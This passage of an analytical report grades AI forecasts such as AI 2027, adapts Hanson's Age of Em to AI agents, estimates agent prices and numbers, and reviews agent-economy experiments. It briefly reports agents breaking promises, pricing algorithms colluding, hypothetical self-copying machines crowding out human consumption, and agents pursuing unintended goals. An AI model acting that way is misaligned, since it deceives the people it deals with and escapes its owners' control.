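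The choice of starting value can change the result a lot. In a made-up case, a scenario starts with AI speeding up research by 20 percent and predicts 40 percent a year later. After a year, the graders estimate 23 percent, but they now think the true starting value was 5. Measured from the original start, AI has made 3 of the 20 points of predicted gain. Measured from the revised start, it has made 18. Lifland gave yet another reading of the 17 percent, as a pace 17 percent slower than predicted. He also called the underlying estimates educated guesses, since nobody can observe the speed-up directly. The two graders explain their most important number differently, so readers shouldn't put much weight on it.

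A grade of 65 percent also doesn't show that the authors actually expected events to move faster than they did. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. If that was right, there was about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly than the scenario.

Other people's forecasts for the same period help show which errors were unusual. One survey asked 421 people about 2025. Epoch AI analysed it in a post written with the AI Futures Project and another group.

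| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 81% |
| Top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 40% | 41% |
| Top score on Cybench, a set of hacking problems | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

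Like the scenario, these forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench. They did worse on revenue and public opinion than on most of the benchmarks. People who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later. A year of results evidently did little to show which view was right, even though the two imply very different futures.

### Three more forecasts in nine months

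The authors pushed their forecasts back during 2025, according to *AI 2027 Update* (2026) by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's original timelines. They then moved the forecasts earlier again, although a reader of the February grading might have concluded that AI was late. The table gives their median dates for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

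| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the change in April came mainly from faster progress on long coding tasks. But Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for automating coding because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much. He had thought AI would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced this to one year. A reader who sees only the new date can't tell how much of the change came from the data and how much from the lower requirement.

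In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. This grade isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65 percent, because they had removed some of the old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They thought the chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, fitted events very well, but the next chapter, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority, was more of a miss.

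The largest change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

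AI's contribution to AI research looked far behind schedule in February but well ahead of it in November. The February grading was a fair summary of 2025 but a poor guide to 2026, because multiplying every later date by the same factor assumes that the ratio between reality and the scenario stays constant. Nobody had graded the scenario's most radical events either, because they were still in the future.

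The November evidence covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, so AI would account for less of the acceleration. He adds that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master other work, where data may be harder to collect. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the shift is in the right direction, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50 percent.

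Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a very different grade using figures from OpenAI and Google on the work that AI does inside those companies. The tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long as the tasks it could complete that reliably at the two companies. So in the same month, reality was five months ahead of the scenario on METR's measure and far behind it on Naam's. Naam's measure is more relevant to wages, because employers pay for finished work, while METR's is more relevant to concerns about a sudden acceleration in AI research.

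### An older scenario and the problem of selection

Kokotajlo had tried the same exercise in *What 2026 looks like*, which he wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He described a plausible 2022, assumed it had happened, described 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. This method can carry an early mistake into every later year.

An outside reader graded the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

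| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 35 claims, 19 were fully correct. The share falls from 78 percent in the first year to 44 percent in the third, as one would expect if errors build up. The grader changed several scores after discussing them with Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, so the result isn't completely independent.

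Kokotajlo reviewed the essay himself when Collier (2026) interviewed him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen that developers would stop relying on ever-larger models and let models work longer before answering, and that AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He told Collier that he made these predictions by asking what the obvious next step was for existing technology. He had expected AI propaganda to split Americans into separate internets with their own technology, which didn't happen. He was too optimistic about how quickly companies would build chip factories, and he expected developers to produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy.

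His best predictions were about what engineers would do next, and his largest error was about how society would respond. He got some social effects roughly right, predicting that AI would not yet raise economic growth and that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots, though that number was too low. Still, the propaganda story most resembles the later chapters of Hanson's book, because in it he reasons from a new technology to politics and culture.

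Kokotajlo has now graded both of his scenarios. People who grade their own forecasts know best what they meant, but they also choose which claims to count and how to treat the doubtful ones. *AI 2027* predicted that AI companies would have no more public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the scenario excludes behaviour that users had encouraged, and Lifland and Kokotajlo left it unclear how far the incident should count, whereas an outsider with a scoring rule would have had to decide. But Lifland and Kokotajlo weren't always generous to themselves. They could have graded the research speed-up from its revised starting point and got a much better result.

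Self-grading matters less than which scenarios get attention. Suppose 200 people publish detailed AI scenarios in the same year, and each has a 2 percent chance of looking impressive five years later through luck alone. There is a 98 percent chance that at least one will. Journalists will interview that person, and few people will hear about the others. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), for instance, opens by giving a "probably D" to a prediction that readers would soon be upvoting posts by AI.

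In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story, and he challenged anyone who held that against him to produce an equally detailed scenario from the same year. It's a fair challenge. He told Collier that such complete stories are rare, and if only a few existed, luck is a weaker explanation for his success. When she asked how much that success should raise her confidence in *AI 2027*, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* covers less time but many more changes in technology, so the earlier scenario's success is an imperfect guide to how well it will do.

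### The record over longer periods

Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that people can foresee more of the distant future than sceptics think. Slate Star Codex quotes his examples. In 1900, the engineer John Watkins described life a century later and, in Hanson's view, got many basic features right. According to a later review, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* was 80 percent correct on computers and communications and 50 percent correct on other technology. Hanson worked with Xanadu, a project that began designing linked electronic documents long before the World Wide Web, and says its members anticipated many of the Web's main features.

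Alexander replies that most of these examples covered only 10 to 30 years and that most of their predictions were simple numbers, such as population size. Only Watkins attempted anything like Hanson's picture of a whole society. Alexander checked Watkins's 28 predictions and found eight that were even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw telephones that could reach anywhere in the world and cameras that could send pictures across it. But he also expected strawberries the size of apples, the extinction of all animals and insects, and an alphabet without C, X or Q.

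Watkins's most instructive error was predicting that people would drop C, X and Q because the letters were inefficient. Alexander sees the same reasoning in Hanson's claim that competition will lead emulations to adopt better institutions, such as prediction markets. English spelling has survived more than a century of competition because a change that would help everyone if widely adopted may not help a person who makes it alone. Anyone forecasting that people will adopt something efficient therefore needs to explain who would gain by adopting it first.

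Xanadu is weaker evidence than it seems. Hanson judged a project he had belonged to, and he chose it after the Web had succeeded. Nobody knows how many teams in the 1980s were equally confident about technologies that never caught on.

The most systematic evidence Hanson offers is a 2013 study by Charbonneau and colleagues. They collected a thousand published technology forecasts and compared the date each gave for a milestone with the date it happened. The forecasts were significantly more accurate than random guesses, even 10 to 25 years ahead, and this was true of many forecasting methods taken separately. Scoring a large collection by a uniform rule avoids much of the selection that affects a few famous examples. But beating random guesses is a weak test, and the study scored the dates of technical milestones. It therefore gives some reason to trust a forecast of when a machine will exist,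 but almost no evidence on whether anybody can work out, decades ahead, how families or religions will change once it does.

### What events have shown about *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book includes a forecast that brain emulations would arrive while other AI was still less than halfway to human-level abilities. That forecast is outdated, because by late 2026 AI agents are in wide use and nobody has emulated a human brain.

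Emulation isn't close, either. In 2024, the international research group FlyWire published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how each cell processes signals.

It's hard to put AI below "halfway", though the measure is debatable, when METR finds that AI is already speeding up research at a leading AI company. If emulations arrive, they will enter a world that already has capable software workers. The forecast about order has therefore failed, while Hanson's separate forecast that emulation will probably become possible within roughly a century isn't due yet.

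The failure doesn't refute Hanson's reasoning about what emulations would do to wages, because that reasoning is conditional: if people can copy workers cheaply and nobody limits the copying, pay will fall towards the cost of hardware. This could be true whichever kind of worker comes first, just as "if the dam breaks, the village will flood" can be true while the dam holds. But the lack of emulations doesn't support the reasoning either.

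Some of his conclusions, including the strong demand for emulated workers, depended on emulations arriving first. These conclusions may still follow from the book's assumptions, but they describe a future that is now very unlikely.

The more general claims are about any worker that runs as software, so AI agents can test them. A grader would need to settle the measurements now, before the results are in. These are some possible tests:

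| Conditional claim | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition pushes the price of software labour towards its running cost | Price and computing cost of a standard task that several companies' agents do equally well | The price stays far above the cost for years, although rivals are free to undercut it |
| Common jobs become cheaper than rare ones because more copies share the cost of training | Prices of common and rare tasks that need similar amounts of computing | Rare tasks cost no more, even where an agent needed expensive special training |
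| Employers concentrate on the best few workers when they can copy anybody | Share of agents' work that goes to the most popular models | Work stays spread over hundreds of models of unequal quality at similar prices |
| The economy grows many times faster once machines can do almost every job | Growth of output after machines reach that point | Growth stays near its old rate for many years |

The first test needs figures for cost as well as price. An AI company that wants customers might sell below cost for a while, and its low price would then look like the result of competition, though investors were covering the loss. The test must also compare equally good agents. If one company's agent drafts better contracts than any rival's, a high price doesn't count against Hanson, because his formula allows a premium where there is little competition. Nobody can run the fourth test yet, since people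 still do many essential jobs.

Experiments with groups of AI agents may help test claims about cooperation and trust. But Hanson's predictions that emulations will fall in love, go to church and treat the end of a short-lived copy like forgetting a party depend on emulations having human minds. Those predictions are as uncertain as they were in 2016, even though the forecast about whether emulations or AI would arrive first has failed. Nobody can grade them until somebody emulates a person.

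## Replacing emulated people with AI agents

Trained AI systems reached the job market before emulations, so they are now the more useful subject for Hanson's kind of analysis. Adapting his scenario means dropping the assumption that workers are copies of scanned people and keeping his other defining assumptions: copying is cheap, factories can expand the supply of hardware, and markets are competitive.

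### Which conclusions carry over

| Conclusion about emulations | Premise it needs | Do AI agents satisfy the premise? |
|---|---|---|
| One trained worker can fill thousands of jobs | Exact copying is cheap | Yes |
| Pay falls towards running cost | Rivals can supply equally good workers | Partly, because the developer of a closed model controls every copy |
| Common jobs cost less than rare ones | Copies share the cost of training | Yes, but one model can also share it across trades |
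| A few workers do most of the work | Employers can copy anyone | Yes, among the models on sale |
| Fast workers live close together | They run fast and gain from talking to each other | Yes for speed; the gain from talking is uncertain |
| Short-lived copies do most of the work | Copies need rest, and accept ending | Agents need no rest, and whether they accept ending depends on training |
| The workforce fills with people who accept low pay | Each worker decides whether to be copied | No, the owner decides |
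| Most workers are over 50 in subjective years | Minds gain skill with age, then lose flexibility | No |
| Clans borrow and bargain as a group | Copies own property and trust each other | No, unless laws and developers arrange it |
| Love, religion and rivalry look familiar | Workers have human motives | No |
| Output doubles within months | Machines can do almost every job | Not yet |

The emulation scenario depends on at least a few able people being willing to work for little. The owner of an AI agent doesn't need anyone's agreement, which simplifies this part of the wage argument. But Hanson's conclusion that hard-working, easily satisfied people would take over the workforce no longer follows, because competition among AI agents selects the ones that customers buy.

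A firm that trains an emulated lawyer can spread the cost only over copies that practise law. An AI developer can train one model to draft contracts, write software and answer customers, and spread the cost over all of these uses. An agent for a rare trade may therefore need little extra training and cost only slightly more than an agent for a common one.

AI agents, like emulated people, can also be run faster, but buyers pay extra for the speed. In Hanson's scenario, a given amount of a mind's work costs the same at any speed. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model on general sale, has a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price per token (a word or piece of a word). A buyer who uses it for an hour therefore pays up to five times as much for 2.5 times the work. If the price reflects the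 cost, firms will save the fast mode for urgent jobs.

Unlike emulated people, AI agents don't have a human life cycle. In Slate Star Codex's example, an employer keeps restoring a rested copy of an emulated surgeon. An AI agent doesn't get tired, but it usually starts each task from the same saved model, so short-lived copies are already normal. It stops working when the developer withdraws the model. According to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a page in a software directory, Anthropic won't retire that model before November 2027, a year after its release.

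Caplan thinks the switch from emulations to AI changes much less than this. In two Econlib pieces, he wrote that Hanson "greatly overstates" the difference and called it "modest". He reasons that employers would choose to copy the most robot-like people. If he is right, several of the conclusions about human motives fail for emulations too. But employers can select only from people who exist. An emulation of the most docile person would still need sleep, take years to learn a trade, and be unable to absorb what its copies had learned, so engineering differences would remain even if the personalities were alike.

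Caplan also expects humans to stay in charge of business and politics as long as AIs are psychologically robot-like. This doesn't follow, because a system with no interest in love or status can still pursue a goal its owner never intended.

### What the analyst has to assume instead

If AI agents replace emulated people, someone else has to receive the earnings. Suppose a client pays 20 dollars an hour for legal work that uses 5 dollars' worth of computing. An emulated lawyer would collect the 20 dollars, pay her 5 dollars of running costs, and keep the rest or use it to repay what she owes. With an AI agent, the remaining 15 dollars might go to its developer or to the law firm that rents it. If competition lowers the price to 5 dollars, clients save the 15 dollars instead. In both cases, the "subsistence wage" is a computing cost that no worker lives on.

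The scenario also needs a rule about who is liable for an agent's mistakes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two options. Governments could require every agent that signs contracts to have a registered human or company that is liable for its actions. But the law seldom holds people liable for what they couldn't foresee, and an agent told to "make a million dollars" could do many things that nobody foresaw. Alternatively, the agent could become a legal person, like a corporation, that can sue, be sued and hold assets that a court can seize. If such an agent holds $10,000 and a bad contract costs its client $1 million, the client recovers only 1 percent, so lawmakers would probably have to require insurance as well.

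Concrete proposals for legal personhood already exist. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes one for a new kind of Delaware entity that an AI agent would manage day to day. The entity could sue and hold property at the agent's direction. The blog also discusses "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can trace to an accountable person, perhaps because the owner has died.

A scenario with AI agents needs a separate assumption about whether the agents will obey. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI to writing an employment contract, since neither can specify what to do in every situation. The agent will be optimising something, but the developer can't be sure what. This problem is more familiar in Hanson's scenario, because employers know roughly what people want.

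Finally, the analyst has to decide whether developers can merge what different copies learn and retrain all the copies on it. This isn't possible with Hanson's emulations. If it is possible with AI agents, employers keep what a short-lived copy has learned, which removes the main drawback of using such copies.

### Firms with no human workers

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) assumes that AI can do basically anything a person can and that copies can merge what they know. He is "25% sure" that his description of such firms is roughly right. In his example, Google replaces its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies plan products, review code and negotiate with customers. A central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what they learn and sends out new specialised copies.

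Ordinary labour in this firm costs only the computing it uses, and most of the expense may be computing for the firm's leadership. Patel imagines Google spending 100 billion dollars a year on computing for the mega-Sundar. Fable 5.2 costs 40 dollars per million output tokens and, according to TrustList, writes 98 tokens a second. At that price and speed, 100 billion dollars would pay for about 800,000 copies writing continuously for a year, excluding the cost of input tokens.

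Such firms could grow very large. Human firms stop growing partly because people communicate slowly and dislike work, and Hadfield and Koh see no reason why AI agents must share either limitation. Agents also produce data as they work, which their owner can use to improve every copy. In a model they cite, if skills learned in one industry transfer to others, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few very large ones.

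Patel doesn't think one firm must take over everything, because a firm's internal plans would still need the outside test of profits and losses. He also sees a new conflict between shareholders and AI managers. The managers would know everything about the firm while shareholders would know no more than they do now, so shareholders would find it harder to tell whether the managers were serving them.

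He expects no such conflict inside the firm, because all the workers share one vision. This depends on whether the original has the right aims and whether copying and retraining preserve them. If the AI manager misunderstands what Google is for, all 30,000 copies may misunderstand it in the same way, whereas 30,000 human managers have different faults and some of them will notice each other's.

*Looking back from 2041*, a scenario posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes similar firms that develop differently. Companies break their work into steps and automate each one, mostly with specialised systems that run briefly. Consultants then automate the design of new workflows, and later management. Big companies have the most data on good management, so they expand into conglomerates until regulators break them up. Most countries still require human boards, though the directors increasingly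 rely on AI. Unlike Patel's mega-Sundar, these firms don't depend on copying whole person-like workers.

### Where agents may depart from economic theory

Hadfield and Koh warn economists against simply relabelling the people in their models as AI agents. Developers build agents to choose the actions that best achieve an objective, which seems to make them ideal subjects for economists, and Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models chose much as textbook consumers would. Some of the evidence behind their warning is old, such as a test in which the best model of 2024 did only 33 percent better than guessing at strategic reasoning. But the warning applies even to agents that are good at economics, because an agent might reason perfectly about the wrong objective, and small departures from theory can have large effects when many agents interact.

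Copying makes this worse. Suppose 10,000 households let AI agents shop for them, and each agent misjudges a product's value by about 10 percent. If the mistakes are independent, the average error is around 0.1 percent and the market price hardly moves. If every household uses a copy of the same model, the agents may all err in the same direction, and the price could be wrong by 10 percent.

Agents may also have options that people lack. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do well by cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other, so in a single round neither cooperates. Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate if each follows the rule "cooperate only if the other program is identical to me", and neither then gains by changing its rule. Hadfield and Koh also warn that owners might make their agents stubborn, because a negotiator who isn't desperate for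 a deal tends to get a better one. If every owner does this, many worthwhile deals will fail. An analyst who tests whether a scenario is in equilibrium should include such moves among each actor's options.

The agents' markets also have to connect to the human economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify agent economies by whether they are designed or emerge on their own, and by how "permeable" their boundary with the human economy is, meaning how easily events on one side affect the other. They expect the current path to lead to an unplanned and highly permeable economy, in which agents take part in existing markets. In one of their examples, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more.

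If the boundary between the agent economy and the human economy is permeable, problems can spread from one to the other. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading apparently helped cause a sudden collapse in share prices, and a crash among agents could spread in the same way. Users with weaker assistants may also keep getting worse deals. Tomašev and colleagues suggest partial separation, perhaps with a special currency for agents and controls on exchanging it. Separation would also limit the benefits, however. If agents' legal work were sealed off from the human market, human lawyers' fees would be protected, but human clients couldn't buy cheap contracts from agents. Each firm gains by connecting its agents to human customers, while everyone shares the risk of a crash, so a planned boundary would need cooperation between many firms or governments.

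### The price of AI labour

For AI agents, Hanson's wage result becomes the claim that the price of AI labour should fall towards the cost of computing if suppliers compete. Prices have fallen recently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* gives the June 2026 price of Fable 5 as 10 dollars per million input tokens and 50 dollars per million output tokens. By November, Fable 5.2 cost 8 dollars for input and 40 dollars for output.

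That 20 percent cut understates the change, because agents spend a lot on rereading. An agent rereads its instructions and earlier work on every turn, and suppliers charge a reduced "cache read" price for this. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's analysis of ten days of coding records, found that cache reads made up 67 percent of the cost of using Fable 5. At the prices charged then, the agent must have reread at least 100 tokens for each token it wrote. The table applies that ratio to an agent that writes 98 tokens a second for an hour, and leaves out new input.

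| Cost of one hour of continuous work | Fable 5, June 2026 | Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 353,000 tokens | $17.64 | $14.11 |
| Rereading 35.3 million tokens | $35.28 | $7.06 |
| Total | $52.92 | $21.17 |

On these assumptions, the hourly price fell by 60 percent in five months. Real agents usually cost less per hour because they spend some of their time waiting for programs to run and people to answer. One blogger's habits also may not be typical.

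The price of using an AI model can fall and still be far above the cost of running it. AI companies rarely reveal that cost, but the prices of open-weight models give a rough upper limit. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anybody with enough hardware can run them and undercut the developer. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists one such model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens. Unless Moonshot is selling at a loss, the model costs less than that to run. Fable 5.2 is priced four times as high per token. If it cost the same to run, at least three-quarters of its price would pay for research, training and profit, but Fable may well cost more to run.

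Prices per token can also mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Cost per task is closer to a wage, since employers pay for finished work. Song (2026), in the Korean outlet Wikitree, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost 2.11 dollars per task in tests by the company Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much per task, though only twice as much per token. TrustList cites 26.54 dollars per task for Fable 5.2, also from Artificial Analysis. If the tasks were the same, Fable cost almost 13 times as much per task as Kimi.

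Few companies supply the best models, which helps keep prices up. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts only four substantial suppliers of closed models (models whose parameters are private). Offering the same model through more sellers doesn't create competition. ModelIndex's *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same standard price for Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

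Competition from open-weight models has the opposite effect. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open one. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds that the lag has averaged four months since January. The gap may be shrinking over the longer run. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, find that open models took about eight and a half months to match the first closed model that reasoned at length, but only five or six months to match the first reliable agents. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, even though an open model scored higher on their tests, so the practical gap may be larger than the scores suggest.

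The wage result therefore applies to a given task only after a delay. Suppose a contract required an agent as capable as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. For about two months, the client had to buy from one of a few companies that kept their models' parameters private. On 4 November, Moonshot published the parameters of a model with the same score, and anyone with the hardware to run it could then offer to do the job. The best agent available can stay expensive for much longer if developers keep producing a better one before rivals catch up.

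A short lead also raises the price developers have to charge. A model that costs 2 billion dollars to train and can earn a premium for only 93 days has to bring in about 21.5 million dollars a day above its running cost to recover that expense. With a year's lead, 5.5 million a day would be enough. Fast imitation makes old abilities cheap, but it gives developers a reason to charge more for new ones or spend less on creating them.

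If agents set the prices, suppliers might not compete even when there are many of them. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, along with evidence from German petrol stations that adopted such software. An agent that negotiates its own fees could learn to do the same.

### How many agents could work at once

The number of agents that existing hardware could run is

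agents = chips × share of chips used for agents × agents per chip.

These values can only be estimated roughly. Suppose the world has AI chips equivalent to between 15 and 60 million Nvidia H100s. The number of agents per chip depends on how many tokens a chip can produce. If a chip rents for 3 dollars an hour, a supplier charging Kimi's output price has to sell 83 tokens a second to cover the rent from output alone. That is roughly one agent working at Fable's speed. The high estimate assumes a model that uses 55 billion parameters per token, which requires about 110 billion calculations per token. An H100 can do about a quadrillion calculations a second. At a fifth of that maximum, it would produce about 1,800 tokens a second, enough for 18 agents.

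| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 15 million | 30 million | 60 million |
| Share used for agents | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Agents per chip | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| Agents working at once | 1.5 million | 45 million | 650 million |

The high figure is more than 400 times the low one. Since agents can work around the clock, 45 million of them would supply as many hours each week as about 190 million people working 40 hours each. An agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's, so the agents wouldn't necessarily be equal to 190 million employees.

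Actual use gives a partial check. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. If all of these were output tokens, they would equal the work of 4.7 million agents writing continuously at 98 tokens a second. If agents reread 100 tokens for each one they write, and Fireworks counts both, the figure falls to about 47,000 agents. Token totals are therefore a poor measure of the workforce unless the company says what it counts.

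Shiller (2025), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, addresses the narrower question of how many digital minds there might be. Shiller counts systems that show enough of certain traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, without requiring consciousness. An estimate based on demand for each use, from virtual friends to office workers, has a median of about 5 million digital minds in 2030, 250 million in 2035 and 870 million in 2045. Another, based on the supply of computing power, gives 44 million in 2030 in a moderate case.

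That last number is close to the middle estimate of 45 million agents, but only by coincidence. Shiller's moderate case assumes that digital minds use 0.01 percent of computing power and takes a small 2023 language model as its benchmark. Raising the share to 30 percent would multiply the result by 3,000.

Shiller's abstract refers to hundreds of millions of digital minds in 2050, while the report's summary allows for billions. The demand estimate goes up to 91 billion. Shiller expects demand to matter more than hardware, and much depends on whether companies want person-like workers or specialised tools. The total also depends on how minds are counted. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, so one continuously available agent could play 28 friends in turn. Hardware for 45 million agents could then support about 1.3 billion friends.

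### An economy without human customers

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* (2016) keeps the fast growth of Hanson's scenario but removes its human-like workers. Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor and its chief executive with software, and its workers with robots. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry materials between other automated firms. In the simplest version, one company uses steel to make mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They trade with each other and grow, although no person wants more of either product.

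A reader on Econlib asked Hanson what emulations would produce and for whom. He replied that a subsistence economy mostly makes what its workers need to subsist, which for emulations includes computers, energy and cooling. Emulations are therefore customers as well as workers. If AI agents have no interests of their own, their computers and energy are only production costs, and someone else has to want the final product.

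Alexander himself objects that every chain of sales should lead back to a human customer, because the first companies sell to people and later ones sell to those companies. Chains of shareholders should likewise lead back to human owners. A rich person could pay for a closed loop of steel and robots but would have no reason to. He concludes that such loops would form mainly by accident, and that if people gave a few organisations goals of their own, those organisations would matter only in proportion to their money.

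But their share of the money could grow. Suppose all firms earn 20 percent a year, and human owners spend a quarter of that, so their firms grow by 15 percent. A firm that owns itself can reinvest everything and grow by 20 percent. If self-owned firms start with 1 percent of all capital, they will have about 8 percent after 50 years and 42 percent after 100. This can only happen if the law lets firms own themselves and human owners don't respond by saving more.

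Badly controlled copying could have the same result without any self-owned firms. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than intended, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the others. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

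People might also stop trading with much stronger agents. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models traders who know that money they spend may not come back to them. With two traders, buying from the other is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the benefit from each dollar. With more traders, in some equilibria the weaker ones buy nothing from the stronger and gain nothing from them. The model holds the total amount of money fixed and leaves out bargaining over prices, so it shows only that this outcome is possible.

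In any of these cases, total output could grow enormously while humans got nothing from it. A scenario of an agent economy should therefore report human consumption separately from total output, and state who has the legal right to withdraw the profits.

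## Checking the conclusions in experiments with AI agents

Real markets may take years to show whether software labour becomes as cheap as Hanson's reasoning implies, and many other things will change in the meantime. In an experiment, researchers can put AI agents in a small economy and change one condition, such as the number of sellers. They can then check whether the agents respond to prices and scarcity as the scenario assumes, whether trade and rules appear when nobody asks for them, and whether the resulting markets are efficient or stable.

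Some researchers use agents as stand-ins for people, perhaps to try out a tax before a government adopts it. Others study how the agents themselves behave. If agents haggle more stubbornly than people do, that is a flaw in a simulation of people but a finding in a study of agents. Only studies of agents' own behaviour bear directly on an economy of agents.

### Agents that need energy to keep running

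In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) asked whether agents would form economic relations if nobody gave them an economic strategy. They built 24 separate worlds of six identical agents, using GPT models in some and DeepSeek models in others, and planned for each world to last 25 days. Every agent started with 38 units of energy. It lost 3 units a day, plus 0.08 each time it called its model, and stopped for good when it had none left. New energy came only from solving three daily cybersecurity puzzles, which yielded 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program checked the answers. Agents could also send messages, vote, run for office and give energy away.

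In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers of energy. Thirty-four of these went to agents that couldn't have met the next daily charge, and 32 of the 34 were large enough to cover it. Agents also made 20 loans across all 24 worlds. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support, won the election, gave the puzzles to others, and later admitted that it had broken its promise.

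In a separate world without puzzles, agents sent 83 messages and chose leaders but transferred nothing. Zhang and Shang infer that accounts, elections and a way to pay aren't enough to produce trade if agents have no productive work. The evidence is weak because they ran only one such world, and agents in two of the 12 worlds with puzzles also made no transfers.

Zhang and Shang's comparison of leaders is stronger. In six worlds, the elected leader assigned the puzzles. In another six, agents held the same elections but a program assigned the puzzles at random. Inequality was 0.085 higher when leaders had real power, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines unequal access to work with unequal energy. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2.5 percent of the time, exactly the limit they had set in advance. Leaders with power also left work unassigned on fewer days.

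In four more worlds, energy was only a number on the screen, and agents kept running without it. Agents made only one transfer in these worlds, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered, but they still competed for puzzles in 89 elections.

This supports the assumption that agents respond to scarcity, at least when scarcity limits what they can do. It is weaker evidence about life at subsistence, because the agents were using up their stored energy, whereas Hanson's copies earn enough to cover their costs indefinitely. Based on the published totals, agents in the main worlds earned about a quarter of the energy they used, and they lasted 11 days on average.

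The result also weakens any assumption that copies of one agent will act as a clan. The copies sometimes rescued each other, but they also competed for office and broke promises. The researchers supplied the tools for voting and payment, and the models had learned about loans and campaign promises from human writing, so the experiment shows when agents use such institutions but not whether they would invent them.

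### Agents that shop

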